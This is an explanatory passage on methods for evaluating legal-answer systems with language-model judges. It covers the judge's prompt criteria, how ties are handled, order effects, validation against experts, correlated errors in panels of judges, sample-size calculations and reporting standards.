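*Inject or Navigate?* (Hany, ElSheraey et al., 2026) compared ways of giving a language model the contracts it needs to answer a legal question. One method put every document into the prompt, and the others retrieved selected passages. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers. In the early runs, its prompt ranked five criteria and included the question and two answers, but no reference answer. The last column of the table suggests how each criterion would have to change for court opinions.

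| Criterion, in order | Rule in the prompt | Change for a court opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | An answer with one wrong fact loses to one whose facts are all right | Separate facts from law, and weigh errors by their effect on the result |
| Completeness | The answer covers every part of the question | Require every charge, defence and part of the sentence, including any fine |
| Specificity | The answer cites the controlling clause and gives exact amounts, dates and parties | Give credit only for citations that passed the earlier checks |
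| Honesty about uncertainty | An answer that flags missing context beats a confident invention | Require the opinion to address disputed points and decide them |
| Clarity | Least important, used to break ties | Keep |

The first rule suits an answer with three or four facts, but an opinion may contain dozens, and a wrong street name should not count as much as an unlawful sentence. The fourth rule suits a legal analyst, who can reply that the documents don't settle the question, but a court has to decide the case even when the evidence is incomplete, by applying the burden of proof.

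None of the five criteria covers contradictions. An opinion that places Chen's case near the bottom of the range and then imposes nine years could do well on all of them, so a version of the prompt for court opinions needs a criterion for consistency. It also needs to include the facts and the law, which the original prompt leaves out.

The prompt permits a tie if the answers are equally good, equally bad or different only in style, and tells the model not to break ties artificially. Hany and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. They also counted hedged verdicts, such as a slight lean towards one answer, as ties.

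In one early run, 11 of the 15 questions had no answer in the documents because the sample included amendments without the agreements they amended. Both methods found no answer, and the resulting ties made them look more alike than they were. A separate verdict of "both unsound" would have exposed the problem. It would also prevent two opinions that impose unlawful sentences from counting as evidence that two systems are equally good.

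Ties can hide real differences too. One retrieval method had three wins, three losses and nine ties against the method that used every document. When Hany and colleagues reran the comparison without allowing ties, the method that used every document won 10 to 5. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of a difference. Evaluations should not remove ties altogether, because *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that forced choices can distort both the selection of a judge model and its evaluation of other systems.

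Researchers should also count declared ties separately from split verdicts, in which the winner changes with the order of the texts, because a split verdict doesn't mean that the model rated the texts as equally good. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined comparisons of search results that were counted as ties because the model chose a different winner in each order. In about 75% of them, the model's confidence in its choice was above 0.95 in both orders.

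Hany and colleagues used a different prompt for their final 20 questions. It gave the judge a verified reference answer and asked which of the two answers was closer to it. This works when the question has one right answer, such as the date a loan falls due. For court opinions, the earlier prompt is a better starting point, because more than one sentence may be lawful in the same case.

### Testing the judge model against blind expert comparisons

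Researchers can test a judge model cheaply, without experts, by giving it two copies of the same opinion and checking that it declares a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) develops tests of this kind, in which any preference must come from the judge rather than the texts. Passing requires no legal knowledge, so researchers also have to compare the model's verdicts with those of lawyers.

For this comparison, at least two lawyers should judge the same pairs without knowing which system wrote each text or which text the model chose. The pairs should come from the systems under evaluation and include some with planted errors. A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. One member of Hany and colleagues' team reviewed 15 verdicts and considered two probably wrong, which gives a 95% interval for the error rate of 2% to 40%.

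The expert sample can also be used to correct the win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for judge models that mark answers as right or wrong, and it also works for pairwise verdicts without ties:

corrected win rate of A = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here p is the win rate that the judge model gives A. The model agrees with the experts in a share a of the cases where they prefer A's text, and in a share b of the cases where they prefer B's. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, perhaps because A's opinions have more impressive citations. If A wins 60% of the model's comparisons, the corrected win rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%, so A's whole lead comes from the judge model's errors.

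The size of the expert sample limits how precise the correction can be. If the experts preferred A in 100 pairs and B in another 100, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, no matter how many cases the judge model has compared.

### Panels of judge models

A panel of several judge models could cancel out the errors of each one, but only if the models make different errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, both measure the loss with the same formula:

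effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, ten judges count as ten independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.206 in a panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, so the panel counts as about 3.5 independent judges.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each judged 91% to 93% of general comparisons correctly. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single model.

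Kohli tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. As a panel, they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. None of these tests used court opinions.

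Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took one, three and five votes from a small Qwen3 model on the misleading pairs in LLMBar, and its accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. Replacing it with the next larger Qwen3 model raised accuracy to 61.7%. But newer versions are not always better judges. Successive releases of MiniMax M2 showed no significant improvement on any of four datasets, and the latest, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

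A panel can also give more weight to its more reliable members. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, call such a panel an "LLM-as-a-jury" and extend the Bradley–Terry model with a value σₖ for each judge k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)/σₖ))

A judge with a low σₖ prefers the stronger text more consistently. If the strengths of two texts differ by 1, a judge with σₖ = 0.5 has an 88% probability of preferring the stronger one, and a judge with σₖ = 2 has a 62% probability. The method, called BT-σ, estimates the strengths and the σₖ values together from the comparisons, without expert verdicts. Judges whose preferences often form cycles tend to get a high σₖ and therefore less weight.

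Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models as judges of news summaries. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.505 with BT-σ and 0.494 when every judge had the same weight. The gain is small, and the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. BT-σ is still useful because a researcher without human ratings would not know in advance which judge was best. On conversational replies, BT-σ raised the average correlation from 0.585 with equal weights to 0.598.

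BT-σ needs the judges' token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. It also measures consistency rather than correctness. A judge model that always prefers the opinion with more citations never produces a cycle, so BT-σ could give it a high weight. If most of the panel has this preference, the final ranking will reflect it. For legal work, a researcher may gain more by spending money on expert comparisons than on additional judge models.

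### How many cases are enough?

On Shi and colleagues' 100-case test, LegalChainReasoner with Llama had a first-choice share of 32%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

which gives 32% ± 9 points, or roughly 23% to 41%. The system therefore did better than the 20% expected from a random choice among five texts. But the version that received the statutes as plain text had 31%, a difference of one case. The interval for this difference runs from about −15 to +17 points, so the test can't show which of the two is better.

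The approximation fails when the sample is very small or the share is near 0% or 100%. One of Hany and colleagues' methods tied on all 18 questions about the documents, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. An exact method gives an interval of 81% to 100%.

Before starting, a researcher should work out how many cases the study needs. A common aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To distinguish a win rate w from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons without ties is about

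n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w)))² / (w − 0.5)²

Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons. A 60% win rate needs about 190, and 52% needs about 4,900. If 40% of comparisons end in ties and the researcher tests only the rest, detecting a 55% win rate among them takes about 1,300 comparisons in total.

Researchers who judge each pair in both orders should combine the two verdicts into one score per case and calculate the confidence interval from those scores. The second verdict shows whether the model is sensitive to order, but it is not an independent case because it concerns the same facts and the same two opinions. Suppose system A wins 58 of 100 cases, with the same verdict in both orders every time. The interval based on 100 cases is 48% to 68%, which includes 50%. If the 200 verdicts are counted separately, the interval narrows to 51% to 65%, and A appears to be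 significantly better even though the second verdicts added no evidence about the systems.

The same error can occur with panels. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs, with ten judge models voting on each pair. On one category of questions, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

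### Agreement measures and significance tests

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared judge models with human raters for Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. The models and raters assessed how relevant retrieved passages were to a legal query. The judges' ranking depended on the measure of agreement. Prometheus2-8x7B had a higher Krippendorff's alpha than LLaMA2-70B (0.43 against 0.32) but a lower Spearman correlation (0.53 against 0.68).

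They recommend several measures, with rank correlations for order and Gwet's AC2 for agreement when most ratings fall into one category. AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses. Suppose a lawyer and a judge model each pass 95 of 100 opinions and agree on 92, of which they both fail only one. Kappa is 0.16, which seems too harsh for 92% agreement, and AC2 is 0.91. But the model passed four of the five opinions that the lawyer failed. When serious errors are rare, the researcher should also report how many of them the model found.

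Pradhan and colleagues compared two retrieval systems on 117 legal queries, with GPT-4o as the judge. They recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two systems' scores by size and compares the total of the ranks favoring each system. This test suits scores that are far from normally distributed. Pairwise verdicts show which system won but not by how much, so the simpler sign test, which counts wins and losses, fits them better.

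Testing several criteria also makes false findings more likely. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 26% if the systems are equally good. Pradhan and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant. After the correction, the newer system was better on relevance, completeness and correctness, and the older one on readability and on avoiding statements that its sources did not support.

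### What a paper should report

- **Judge model:** the exact version, the settings and the date. Shi and colleagues print their prompt but do not name the judge model.
- **Prompt:** the full text, including any facts, provisions or reference opinion, and the rule for answers that a program can't read. In one experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, unreadable first-round verdicts counted as votes for the first answer.
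- **Order:** whether each pair ran in both orders, and how often the verdict changed.
- **Ties:** separate counts of declared ties, split verdicts and pairs in which both texts were unsound, with the formula for the win rate.
- **Field of candidates:** every system in each comparison, with results for each pair. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of a common baseline matters as much as the choice of judge.
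- **Text lengths:** the median for each system, and how often the longer text won.
- **Intervals:** the number of independent cases, with an interval for every win rate and for the differences that support the main conclusions.
- **Expert agreement:** the number and qualifications of the experts, their agreement with one another and with the judge model, and the share of planted errors that the model caught.
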